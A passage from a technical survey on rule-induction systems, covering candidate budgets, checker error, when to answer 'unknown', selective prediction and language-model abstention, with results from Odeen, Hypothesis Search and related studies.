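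*NOVA* (2026) describes this trade-off with a simple model in which the false acceptance rate falls as a power of the effort spent checking each candidate. In this model, more checking is worthwhile when wrong candidates are plentiful, when the checker starts out lenient, or when new right answers are scarce. Late in a search, wrong candidates are likely to be plentiful and new right answers scarce, since the easy games are already solved.

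Repeating the same check may add nothing. Iyengar compared one verdict from a randomly chosen language model with the majority of nine such verdicts, using eight models as judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. On mathematics problems, the extra verdicts brought essentially no gain. A third of the wrong answers there were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote tended to accept them too.

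The CRN's checker has fixed weights and should give the same verdict every time, so running it again is pointless. A more thorough check would require more known examples or a different checker.

How strict the checker should be also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar examined a software-repair agent whose attempts were filtered by a language model. With a single attempt, filtering reduced the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded some correct repairs and there was no other attempt to use instead. Using no filter worked best for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. These results count giving no answer as a failure, just like a wrong answer. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a strict filter may be worthwhile even for one attempt.

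### Choosing a budget and deciding when to stop

The budget can be set using solved tasks that neither network saw in training:

1. Generate a long list of candidates for each task and find the first one equivalent to the true rule.
2. For each t, plot the share of tasks in which that candidate is among the first t. This is the recall curve.
3. For each t, also count how often the system would return a wrong rule.
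4. Stop raising t when the extra right answers are no longer worth the extra wrong ones and the computation.

If the candidates are independent draws, their order is arbitrary, and a single ordering gives a noisy curve. Brown and colleagues average over all orderings. If c of n draws are right, the chance that a random t of them include at least one right answer is

1 − C(n − c, t) / C(n, t),

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n. With three right answers among 300 draws, a budget of 50 would find one 42% of the time.

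Step 3 matters because the recall curve keeps rising after actual success levels off. In a test with a simulated imperfect checker, Iyengar fitted a power law to success over 32 attempts and extended it to 8,192. Its predictions were off by an average of 7.6 points, while those of a formula that included the checker's errors were off by 1.9. A planning method that used such formulas and a small set of solved tasks came within 0.8 points of the best possible budget split in every setting.

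If the known examples form a separating set and the checker is reliable, the system should stop at the first candidate that fits every example, because any other candidate that did would mean the same thing. Based on the recall figures above, the CRN would then need to score at most about 136 candidates per game on average, instead of 300.

Without a separating set, it is worth generating more candidates for a while after one fits every known example, to look for rivals that also fit but label some new row differently. Finding none is only weak evidence that none exist, since the generator may have failed to propose one. Finding rivals improves accuracy only if the system uses them, for example by asking for the label of a row on which the candidates disagree.

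The computation saved by stopping early can go to unsolved tasks. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about the same success. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised success by 0.56 points on average. The tests in that experiment rarely accepted wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues showed that with a more lenient checker, extra attempts on unsolved tasks carry the highest risk of accepting a wrong answer. Those attempts therefore need stricter checking.

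In Odeen, the system could try 300 candidates first and search exhaustively only when none fits, in about one game in five. This would average about 10 seconds per game, compared with 48 for exhaustive search, and should win nearly as many games. Starting with ten candidates and trying 300 only if they fail would save about a third of the generator calls, but it would be slower on the hardware Norelli and colleagues used. Finding a rule took 0.35 seconds with ten candidates and 0.72 with 300, so a first round that fails in 65% of games would add more time than it saves.

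## When to answer "unknown"

If no candidate fits all 32 known rows, the system can return the best one anyway or answer "unknown". Norelli and colleagues tried both policies on the same 1,132 games, using the networks from the main experiment.

| | Best-score policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 880 | 861 |
| Wrong | 252 | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 271 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 76% |
| Share of answers that were wrong | 22% | 0% |

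When some candidate fits every known row, both policies return it, so they differ only in the other 271 games. In those games the best-score policy was right 19 times (7%) and wrong 252 times.

A perfect record over 861 answers doesn't mean that the strict policy's error rate is zero. With a true error rate of 0.35%, 861 right answers in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. An answer also counts as right if its labels are right, even when its sentence misstates the rule. Under the best-score policy, the CRN's sentence was equivalent to the true rule in only about 834 games, so at least 27 of the strict policy's 861 answers must be garbled sentences for which the learned checker happened to produce the right labels.

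The 252 games include the one about touching pyramids, where the CRN's rule counted the wrong pyramid but still labeled 95% of the new rows correctly. The strict policy gave no wrong answers, so it must have answered "unknown" in this game.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −c. Over the 1,132 games, the best-score policy then scores 880 − 252c and the strict policy scores 861. They are equal when c is 19/252, or about 0.075, so answering "unknown" is better when a wrong answer does more than about a thirteenth as much harm as a right one does good. Because the policies differ by only 19 right answers, the break-even value of c could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.12. If c is 1, the strict policy scores 861 and the best-score policy scores 628.

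The same reasoning works for a single answer. If it has a probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)c on average. This is more than zero when

p > c/(1 + c).

So when c is 1, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% when c is 3 and 90% when c is 9. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

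Answering "unknown" may have some value, for example because it triggers a slower search that usually succeeds. If that value is u, the condition becomes p > (u + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1, the system needs to be more than 75% sure when u = 0.5, compared with 50% when u = 0.

Choosing which questions to answer is called selective prediction, or selective classification when the answers are labels. Its two basic measures are the answer rate, usually called coverage, and the share of answers that are wrong. They need to be read together, since a system can avoid all errors by never answering. To test whether a system picks the right questions, researchers compare it with another at the same answer rate. By this test, the strict policy chose very well on the Odeen games. It answered 861 of them with no errors, while the best-score policy would have gotten about 192 wrong if it had answered 861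 picked at random.

Chow's rule needs a probability, but the CRN produces a hit count. A builder can convert one into the other using solved games that neither network saw in training:

1. Run the system on each game and record the best candidate's hit count.
2. Group the games by that count and find the share of right answers in each group.
3. In new games, answer only if the share for that count is above c/(1 + c).

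In Odeen, the share was 100% for games with 32 hits and 7% for all other games combined. The 19 right answers probably came mostly from games with 31 hits, because a checker this accurate rarely makes two mistakes in 32 rows. As a made-up example, if 100 games had a best score of 31 and 18 of those answers were right, answering them would be worthwhile as long as c was below 18/82, or 0.22. A policy that allowed one miss would then suit someone for whom errors matter only a little.

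The harm an error does also depends on what the answer is for. Someone who wants labels may have no use for the rule. In the 271 disputed games, the best-score policy labelled at least 91% of the new rows correctly. Those labels are worth having until a wrong one does about ten times as much harm as a right one does good. For someone who wants the true rule, the same answers stop being worth giving once a wrong rule does 0.075 times as much harm as a right one does good.

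A best guess is also better than "unknown" when a person will check it before relying on it. An error then wastes only the time spent checking, and a nearly correct rule can help the person find the right one. The CRN's rule about touching pyramids has the right pieces and relation, so a person could correct it by moving the number from one pyramid to the other. The system could show such a rule with the known rows it fails on and clearly mark it as not fitting.

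### Is any generator safe?

Norelli and colleagues write that the CRN can use a generator "of any quality" and safely return "unknown" when the true rule is not among the candidates. If this is right, a poor generator lowers the answer rate but never causes a wrong answer. The claim requires an accurate checker, a language that can express the true rule, and known examples that form a separating set.

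The first condition is hard to meet because one checker error in 32 rows rejects the true rule. If the checker is right on each row with probability a, and its errors are independent, the true rule passes with probability a³². A wrong rule that conflicts with exactly one known row passes if the checker errs on that row and no other, which has probability (1 − a) × a³¹. The table uses three of the accuracies that Norelli and colleagues measured for their learned checkers.

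| Checker's accuracy per row | True rule passes all 32 rows | Wrong rule that conflicts with one row passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 91% | 0.3% |
| 98.7% | 66% | 0.9% |
| 92.4% | 8% | 0.7% |

When the true rule fails the check, the system answers "unknown" more often than it needs to, which is safe but unhelpful. When a wrong rule passes, the system gives a wrong answer. Each wrong rule has only a small chance of passing, but a poor generator can propose many of them, so it causes wrong answers too unless the checker is almost perfect. For example, if the generator never finds the true rule and proposes 50 rules that each conflict with one known row, a checker that is 98.7% accurate will pass at least one of them in about 35% of games.

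A real checker is more likely to misread particular words than to make independent errors, so the 8% in the table may be far too low. A checker that misread only "surrounded by" could average 92% and still pass most true rules, but it would fail every time on rules that use that phrase.

Norelli and colleagues report the strict policy's results only for a checker whose accuracy rounded to 100.0%. The policy lost 19 of the 880 right answers, about as many as independent errors would produce at 99.93% accuracy per row. Their remark that the strict policy "barely deteriorates" performance therefore applies to a nearly perfect checker. The same networks trained on 500 rules, with a checker that was right on 92% of rows, would have been a much harder test.

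If the language can't express the true rule, every rule the system could return is wrong, and the only safe answer is "unknown". But a wrong rule may still fit all the known examples. If the true rule is "an odd number of red blocks", then "exactly 1 red block" is wrong only on rows with three or five red blocks, which make up 3.7% of all rows. A random sample of 32 rows contains none of these 30% of the time. Then "exactly 1 red block" gets a perfect score even if the checker makes no errors, and the strict policy returns it.

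If the known examples don't separate the true rule from the wrong ones, a wrong rule can pass by chance even when the language contains the true one. Odeen met all three conditions because its designers chose the rules and the rows, and it had enough solved games to train an excellent checker. With real data, a builder can measure the checker's accuracy but can only guess whether the other two conditions hold, so a test on fresh examples is a better guide to the error rate than whether a rule passed.

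### When some labels are wrong

The strict policy also assumes that the known labels are correct. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, the true rule fits all 32 examples only 19% of the time, even with a perfect checker. Allowing a few misses keeps the true rule but also accepts more wrong ones. The table shows how often each rule passes on random examples for each number of allowed misses. Its two wrong rules disagree with the true one on 10% and 20% of all cases.

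| Misses allowed | True rule passes | Rule wrong on 10% of cases passes | Rule wrong on 20% of cases passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 52% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 79% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 93% | 33% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 53% | 11% |

With four misses allowed, the true rule almost always passes, but so do about half of the rules that are wrong on 10% of cases. No cut-off works well with only 32 examples. With 320, the true rule would miss about 16 on average, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of cases would miss about 45. With a cut-off of 28 misses, the chances of rejecting the true rule and of accepting the wrong one would then each be less than 1%.

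Another remedy is to label each example three times and take the majority. If the errors are independent, this reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.7%, and the true rule then fits all 32 examples 79% of the time. Repeated labelling helps little if the same ambiguous examples confuse the labeller every time.

Wrong labels also undermine a separating set. If only one known row separates the true rule from a rival and that row's label is wrong, the rival scores one hit more than the true rule, and even the best-score policy selects the rival. With 20 such rivals, each separated by a different row, at least one outscores the true rule 64% of the time. When the examples can be chosen, separating each rival from the true rule on several rows reduces this risk. With three rows, a given rival outscores the true rule only if at least two of the three labels are wrong, which happens 0.7% of the time.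 Error-correcting codes protect messages in the same way, by making valid messages differ in several places.

Whether a system should ever keep a rule that conflicts with an example is also a philosophical question. In *Machine Guessing*, a defence of Popper's critical rationalism, Miller explains that experience never serves to suggest hypotheses, only "to exclude them". The strict policy follows Popper, but the best-score policy does not, because it excludes nothing and returns the top-ranked candidate even if the data have refuted it. A policy that allows misses can be compatible with Popper's view if there is an independent reason to think that some labels are wrong, because he accepted that observations can be mistaken. That reason should come from something like relabelling the examples, not from a wish to save a favourite rule.

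Miller also holds that surviving a test doesn't justify a hypothesis. On this view, a rule that fits all 32 rows is a guess that nothing has refuted yet. Odeen's separating sets allow a stronger conclusion only because someone has guaranteed in advance that one of the expressible rules is true.

### Finding out why the answer was "unknown"

An answer of "unknown" can have several causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, generating more candidates can't help if the language has no word for the pattern. A system would be more useful if it returned the cause, or at least the evidence for it, instead of only "unknown".

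| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The generator did not propose the true rule | A longer or exhaustive search finds a rule that fits | Generate more candidates, or train the generator on more rules |
| The language can't express the true rule | Even an exhaustive search finds nothing that fits | Add words or kinds of rule to the language |
| Some labels are wrong | Labelling the missed examples again gives different labels | Correct the labels, or allow some misses |
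| The checker made an error | A person or a second checker applies the rule differently to a missed example | Retrain or replace the checker |
| Several fitting rules disagree | They give opposite labels to some new example | Get the true label of that example |

The first things to check are the examples that the best candidate missed. If there are only one or two, a person can test for wrong labels and checker errors in a few minutes by relabeling those examples and applying the rule to them by hand. If the candidate missed many, the true rule is probably not on the list, and the next step is to search longer. The hardest cause to confirm is that the language cannot express the rule, because a search through a large language may fail only because it was too short.

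In Odeen, most of the "unknown" answers occurred because the generator failed to propose the true rule. In 19 of the 271 games, the best candidate was right but the checker had counted a miss. About 11 more would probably remain unsolved even with exhaustive search, since that wins only 99% of games. That leaves about 240 games in which the generator failed.

The strict policy doesn't detect disagreement between fitting rules. It requires only that a rule fit the known examples, so it returns one fitting rule even if another gives different labels. A more careful version would compare all the fitting rules and answer "unknown" if any two disagreed on new rows, though it could still label the rows on which they all agree. This comparison takes little computation because the checker runs only on the few rules that passed.

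### Abstention in language models

Odeen's main score, NRS, rewards guessing because it counts "unknown" as a lost game. The best-score policy therefore scores higher than the strict policy, 77.7% against 76.1%, although it gave 252 wrong answers and the strict policy gave none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests of language models have the same flaw, and that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods.

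Kalai and colleagues argue that if a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, a guess can only help, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose and improve their models, so they end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is Chow's rule with the penalty announced in advance. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

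The same team tested the idea in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026. They gave four frontier models 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. In one condition, each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This reduced accuracy for all four models but reduced errors by more. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers avoided gives the break-even penalty for a wrong answer, calculated the same way as for the CRN.

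| Model | Right answers lost, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

The consistency check gives up more right answers for each wrong one it avoids than the CRN's test against known examples does. It is still worth using whenever a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right one does good. Ordinary accuracy gives wrong answers no penalty, so it makes the check look harmful. In the article's example of the same effect, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-5-mini made many fewer errors because it often abstained.

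Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer only partly works. The four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by always abstaining.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain, not to the threshold. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model is weighing its chance of being right.

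Moon got better control by applying the threshold outside the model. The model judges whether its own answer is true, and a separate program converts that judgement into a probability, using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the probability exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the program released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75 it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 it released 4%, of which 89% were right. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and used it on another with less familiar subjects, the system did worse at 0.75 than if it had never answered. Converting a CRN's hit counts into probabilities carries the same risk if the new games differ from the solved ones.

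Training the models to follow the threshold also gave fragile results. One model that Moon trained to abstain answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised that to more than 93%.

All these questions had answers, even if the model didn't know them, but some questions can't be answered, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on body weight and the dog's weight isn't given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with missing information, false premises and answers that nobody knows. The researchers made some of them by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

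Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning made two models abstain 24% less often on average, even on mathematics. These models sometimes invented the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. The 20 models date from the time of GPT-4o and o1, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but *Twin Worlds* (2026) still describes reliable abstention as a challenge.

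Part of the problem may be that models don't act on what they can already detect. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems internally but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change this by directly adjusting a model's internal activity. The adjustment raised abstention from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective questions, ambiguous questions and questions about recent events. But it also raised abstention on ordinary conversation from at most 14% to at least 64%. For example, one adjusted model replied to "Hey man, what's up?" that there was no prior conversation or context.

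The CRN avoids this difficulty because its "unknown" depends on hit counts, not on the generator's confidence. A model asked to explain a set of labelled examples can also test its answer against them, whether or not it was trained on puzzles of that kind, but a model answering a factual question from memory usually has no such examples.

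## Building the procedure from a general-purpose language model

The CRN had to learn the language of its rules from 1,438 solved games. A general-purpose language model has already learned what "at least" and "touching" mean, so a builder can skip this training and prompt it to propose rules for a few labelled examples.

The procedure is less certain when a rule can be any English sentence, because nobody can list all the alternatives and confirm that the known examples form a separating set. For the same reason, if the search fails, the system can't try every rule instead. The builder also has to choose a checker, since there are no solved games to train one on.

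### Choosing a checker

The simplest checker is the language model itself, which reads a rule and one example and answers yes or no. It can handle rules that nobody could write as a program. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* includes a shopping assistant that uses a language model to decide whether a product fits a customer's answers. This checker's typical error is to misapply a correct rule, and under the strict policy one such error is enough to reject the rule. It also requires many model calls, since testing 64 rules on 32 examples one at a time takes 2,048.

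Alternatively, the model can translate each rule into a program, which a computer then runs on the examples. Running the program takes very little computation and normally gives the same result every time. The typical error is a faulty translation. A bug in the program can cause a true rule to be rejected. The model may also keep revising the program until it fits the examples but no longer matches the rule as worded, which lets a false rule pass.

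With a formal-logic evaluator, the model writes the rule as a logical formula from the start. The evaluator interprets formulas without error, but someone must first describe every example in a fixed vocabulary. Its typical failure is accepting a long formula that fits the known examples case by case but does not capture the pattern behind them.

A logic evaluator suits examples given as objects with listed properties, and a program suits numbers, text and grids. A model judge makes sense mainly for rules about meaning.

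### Hypothesis Search

Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, built an early system of this kind from GPT-4, with programs as the checker. They tested it on 100 puzzles from the first version of ARC, with the coloured grids written as arrays of numbers. For each puzzle, the system goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the example grids, along with two other puzzles and their human-written rules, and proposes 64 rules in words.
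2. GPT-4 condenses the 64 rules into 8.
3. GPT-4 writes 8 Python programs for each of the 8 rules, or 64 in all.
4. A computer runs the programs on the example grids. If one reproduces every output, the system uses it on the new grid.
5. If none does, GPT-4 sees what went wrong with each program and revises it, for up to three rounds.

Step 2 saves money, because testing one rule cost up to $1.50 and testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle. But the condensed rules were often vague, and condensing sometimes lost the correct rule.

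| Method | Puzzles solved, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Predict the new grid directly | 17 |
| Apply a rule in words, without a program | 19 |
| Write 64 programs without stating rules | 23 |
| Full system: 64 rules, cut to 8, with 8 programs each | 30 |
| A person picks a correct rule from the 64, and GPT-4 writes programs | 33 |
| A person writes the rule, and GPT-4 writes programs | 45 |

The second row shows that GPT-4 would have been a poor checker. It scored 19 whether it used its own rules or human-written ones, while programs written from the human rules solved 45. But producing a whole grid is harder than giving a yes-or-no label, so these scores overstate how badly GPT-4 would do on a task like Odeen.

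A correct rule was among the 64 candidates for only 49 puzzles, and GPT-4 turned it into a working program for 33 of them. Better rules alone would have had a limited effect, since 55 puzzles remained unsolved even with human-written rules. Translating rules into programs was at least as serious a problem here as generating them, whereas in Odeen the generator caused nearly all the failures.

One human-written rule mentioned a "color pattern on the left side", and GPT-4's program wrongly treated the first three columns as the pattern. GPT-4 described the pattern as a "3x3 colored square" in its own rule for the same puzzle, and that version worked. So a description clear to a person may be too vague for the model that writes the program.

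The full system solved 30 puzzles, but for two of them, none of the original 64 rules was correct. Condensing the rules may have improved them, or GPT-4 may have revised the programs until they worked for reasons not stated in the sentences. In the second case, the returned sentence would not explain the answer.

All but one of the programs that fitted every example grid also got the new grid right. Wrong programs seldom pass by luck on this kind of puzzle because they have almost no chance of reproducing a whole grid, though they could easily match a yes-or-no label.

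If no program fits after the last revision, the system still answers, using the program that fits the most examples, which is the best-score policy. It got 70 of the 100 puzzles wrong. Answering "unknown" whenever no program fitted would have avoided nearly all of those errors.

With only 100 puzzles, the gap between 23 and 30 could be partly luck, but two other tests gave the same ranking. On tasks that turn one list of numbers into another, direct prediction solved 31%, programs alone 59%, and rules followed by programs 69%. On one-dimensional versions of ARC puzzles, the figures were 40%, 61% and 73%. On 89 string-editing tasks, programs solved 94.3% whether or not a rule was stated first. GPT-4 could probably write those programs without an intermediate step.

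ARC scores have risen greatly since then. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning competition score of 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles that Wang and colleagues used. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the next competition's winner, announced in December 2026, scored 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%.

Some of the strongest systems still propose and test programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its agents write and test programs independently, and a further step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices, so it doesn't measure the value of this procedure alone.

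### Weighing rules instead of picking one

Hypothesis Search uses one program and discards the rest. Another approach is to keep many rules, give each a probability, and let them all contribute to the prediction. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, did this with rules that a language model proposed in words. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a rule h is proportional to

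p(h) × Πₓ p(x | h).

The prior, p(h), is the probability of rule h before any examples are given. The likelihood, p(x | h), is the probability of example x if the rule is true. The system scales the weights to add up to 1. The chance that a new item belongs to the concept is then the total weight of the rules that include it.

This can separate rules that fit the same number of examples. In the Number Game, a learner sees a few members of a hidden set of numbers between 1 and 100, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" both fit all four. Ellis assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the set, so each number in a set of n has a likelihood of about 1/n. The range contains 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so one example favours "powers of two" by 50 to 7. Four examples favour it by (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1, because four random even numbers would very rarely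 all be powers of two.

Ellis also allows a small probability that an example is a random number from 1 to 100, so one stray number lowers a rule's weight without eliminating the rule. A language model translates each rule into Python to determine which numbers the rule includes. Ellis notes that a neural network could check the numbers instead, which would allow fuzzier comparisons.

With 50 to 100 proposed rules, the system's predictions closely matched people's ratings of which other numbers belonged to the set. An older model of the same task considered more than 5,000 rules. The closest match required a prior fitted to human judgements, and the study had only eight participants.

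A larger experiment used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes. With 100 proposals per batch of examples, the system accounted for 81% of the variance in people's answers, and its accuracy was within 3% of theirs. Ellis then added the concept "shapes with the majority color", which people learned quickly. The system learned it too, but a rival program searched a hand-written logical language that could not express it, because the designer had not anticipated such a concept when choosing the language's 28 basic terms. The main benefit of an open space of rules is that it can include concepts the designer did not anticipate.

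After each new example in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, GPT-4 reads all the examples so far and the whole current pool of rules, then proposes revised rules, each with a Python program. The system recalculates the rules' weights and draws a new pool in proportion to them, so strong rules appear several times and weak ones tend to disappear. Statisticians call this method sequential Monte Carlo and call each rule in the pool a particle.

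For number concepts, the prior is proportional to e^(−words), so each extra word divides a rule's weight by about 2.7. The chance that an example is mislabelled starts at 1 in 100, so each miss divides the weight by 99. One more hit therefore offsets about 4.6 extra words. These settings give the following weights for the eight-row game, where "at least" again counts as one word.

| Rule | Words | Misses | Weight |
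|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 red pyramid | 4 | 0 | 98.3% |
| At least 1 red pyramid | 4 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Exactly 1 red pyramid or at least 2 blue blocks | 9 | 0 | 0.7% |
| At least 1 pyramid | 3 | 2 | 0.03% |

Under Liu and Cropper's weights, the two rules with misses outvoted the right one on row 2. Here they share only about 1% of the weight, so the vote gets row 2 right. But the result depends on the prior. With 1/words², the milder prior that the same work uses for Zendo, the long rule would keep about 16% of the weight.

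The experiments measure how well the system predicts human behaviour, not how often it finds the right rule. One used 250 algorithms that turn one list of numbers into another. With only five proposals, the system outperformed a specialised search of up to 500,000 programs at predicting which algorithms people would find hard. In Zendo, it predicted people's answers better than a model built for that data, but its predictions eventually got worse as the search budget grew.

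The system also reproduced a human weakness, which is that the order of the examples affects the rule people choose. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep to it even when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. The formula for the weights gives the same result in any order, so the effect comes from keeping only a small pool of candidate rules. The system may have dropped the better rule before the evidence for it arrives. This effect is useful in a model of human thinking but harmful in a solver. A builder can reduce it by asking the language model for new rules from time to time, with the examples in a different order.

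A system also can't use the weights alone to decide when to abstain, because they add up to 1 even if every rule in the pool is bad. A rule that misses a third of the examples can have 98% of the weight if the other rules are worse. The system therefore also needs to check the leading rule's hit rate.

### Repairing rules with exact logic

A rule that misses a few examples may need only a small correction. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) combines a language model with a program that makes such corrections and an evaluator that checks them exactly. Each problem shows several small worlds of objects, with two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. Some objects are labeled, and the task is to find one formula that picks out exactly those objects in every world. The formula might be "x has property P, and x stands in relation R to something with property Q".

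The language model writes a formula φ, and the evaluator lists every object that φ wrongly includes or leaves out. If φ wrongly includes objects, the repair program looks for a condition r that excludes them and tries "φ and r". If φ leaves objects out, the program tries "φ or e", where e is a condition that covers the missing ones. It keeps an edit if the new formula makes fewer errors, or makes the same number and is simpler. The next prompt includes the best formula so far and its remaining errors. The procedure calls the model at most six times. Once a formula fits, the program shortens it without changing its predictions on the known worlds.

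Batzoglou compared this with giving the same model its original prompt up to six times. Hypothesis Frontier fitted more problems in all nine comparisons, by 6.2 to 25.0 percentage points, and seven of the differences were statistically clear. In the runs with complete records, the best repair reduced errors in 83% to 98% of faulty formulas but fully corrected only 1% to 8%.

Batzoglou also tested each final formula on worlds that were not used in the search. The table shows results for five of the models on 64 hard problems. In each pair, the first figure is for repeated prompting and the second for Hypothesis Frontier.

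| Model | Fits every known world | Also correct on every new world |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.1% → 89.1% | 29.7% → 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.2% → 81.2% | 28.1% → 32.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.5% → 51.6% | 25.0% → 18.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% → 34.4% | 15.6% → 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 18.8% → 34.4% | 15.6% → 18.8% |

Most of the gain disappears on new worlds. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the method fitted the known worlds in 16 more problems but found only three more formulas that also held on new worlds. With Grok 4.5, it found four fewer formulas that held on new worlds. Many of the extra formulas fit the known worlds by treating them case by case. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitting formulas averaged 256 elements before the final shortening and 197 after it.

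Formulas no longer than the one that generated the labels were always correct on the new worlds. At most 1.7% of those more than 25 elements longer were correct. A builder can't apply this test directly, because it requires knowing the length of the rule that generated the labels. Across all the versions tested on the 64 problems, shortening overlong formulas raised the share of problems with a formula correct on every new world only from 18.9% to 20.0%.

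A solver that used no language model was better at finding the real rule. It searched mainly for short formulas of a few expected forms. On a broader set of 300 problems, it found a rule that fitted the known examples in 59.7% and was also correct on new worlds in 54.3%. Hypothesis Frontier with DeepSeek V4 Pro fitted the examples in more problems, 67.3%, but was also correct on new worlds in only 35.7%. The theory of chance fits predicts this difference, because the solver searched a smaller set of possible rules. However, the solver's search forms were designed for this benchmark, and few real problems come with such a list.

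### Do models prefer simple rules?

An exact evaluator accepts a list of special cases as readily as a general rule, so the preference for simple rules has to come from the generator or from how the system ranks candidates. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether language models have this preference. Their test, INABHYD, uses invented categories, such as rompuses and sarpers, which are both kinds of dalpist. In one problem, Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The simplest explanation is "Dalpists are rainy". Explaining the same facts by saying separately that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy would take three statements.

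Sun and Saparov measure how often a model explains all the observations and how often it gives the simplest explanation. They also score the quality of each explanation by taking the average number of times its statements appear in the proofs of the observations and dividing that by the same average for the simplest explanation. In the example, "Dalpists are rainy" appears three times, while each of the three separate statements appears once, so the longer explanation scores 1/3. An explanation that fails to cover every observation scores zero.

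When a problem needed only one statement and the categories had a single level, models generally scored above 80% on both measures. When a problem needed several statements, most models fell from above 80% to below 50% as the categories went from one level to two. The newer models, GPT-5.4 and o3, did better, but they too explained the observations more often than they found the simplest explanation.

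Models commonly reversed a relationship (saying "all mammals are cats" instead of "all cats are mammals"), added unnecessary statements, invented names, or repeated an observation as if it were an explanation. A checker would catch many reversals, but it would accept a repeated observation because the observation fits the data, even though it predicts nothing new.

Preferring short answers is only a partial remedy. For each of 100 problems, three people chose the best of three explanations. The quality score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time, while a rule based on length agreed 51% of the time. A prior based on word count is therefore a rough substitute for one based on how much each statement explains.

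### Finding a rule or applying it

A system that fails at a task may not have found the rule, or it may have found it and applied it badly. In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving models the true rules. In their puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid, and hidden rules determine which paths are valid. After a failed attempt, the game highlights the squares where the path broke a rule.

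Each model played the first five levels of eight games, five times. It received either no extra text, general advice on how to investigate, or a written statement of the rules about as long as the advice. The score compares how many moves the model needed with how many people needed. An unsolved level scores zero, and a score of 100 means the model was roughly as efficient as people on every level.

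| Model | No extra text | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

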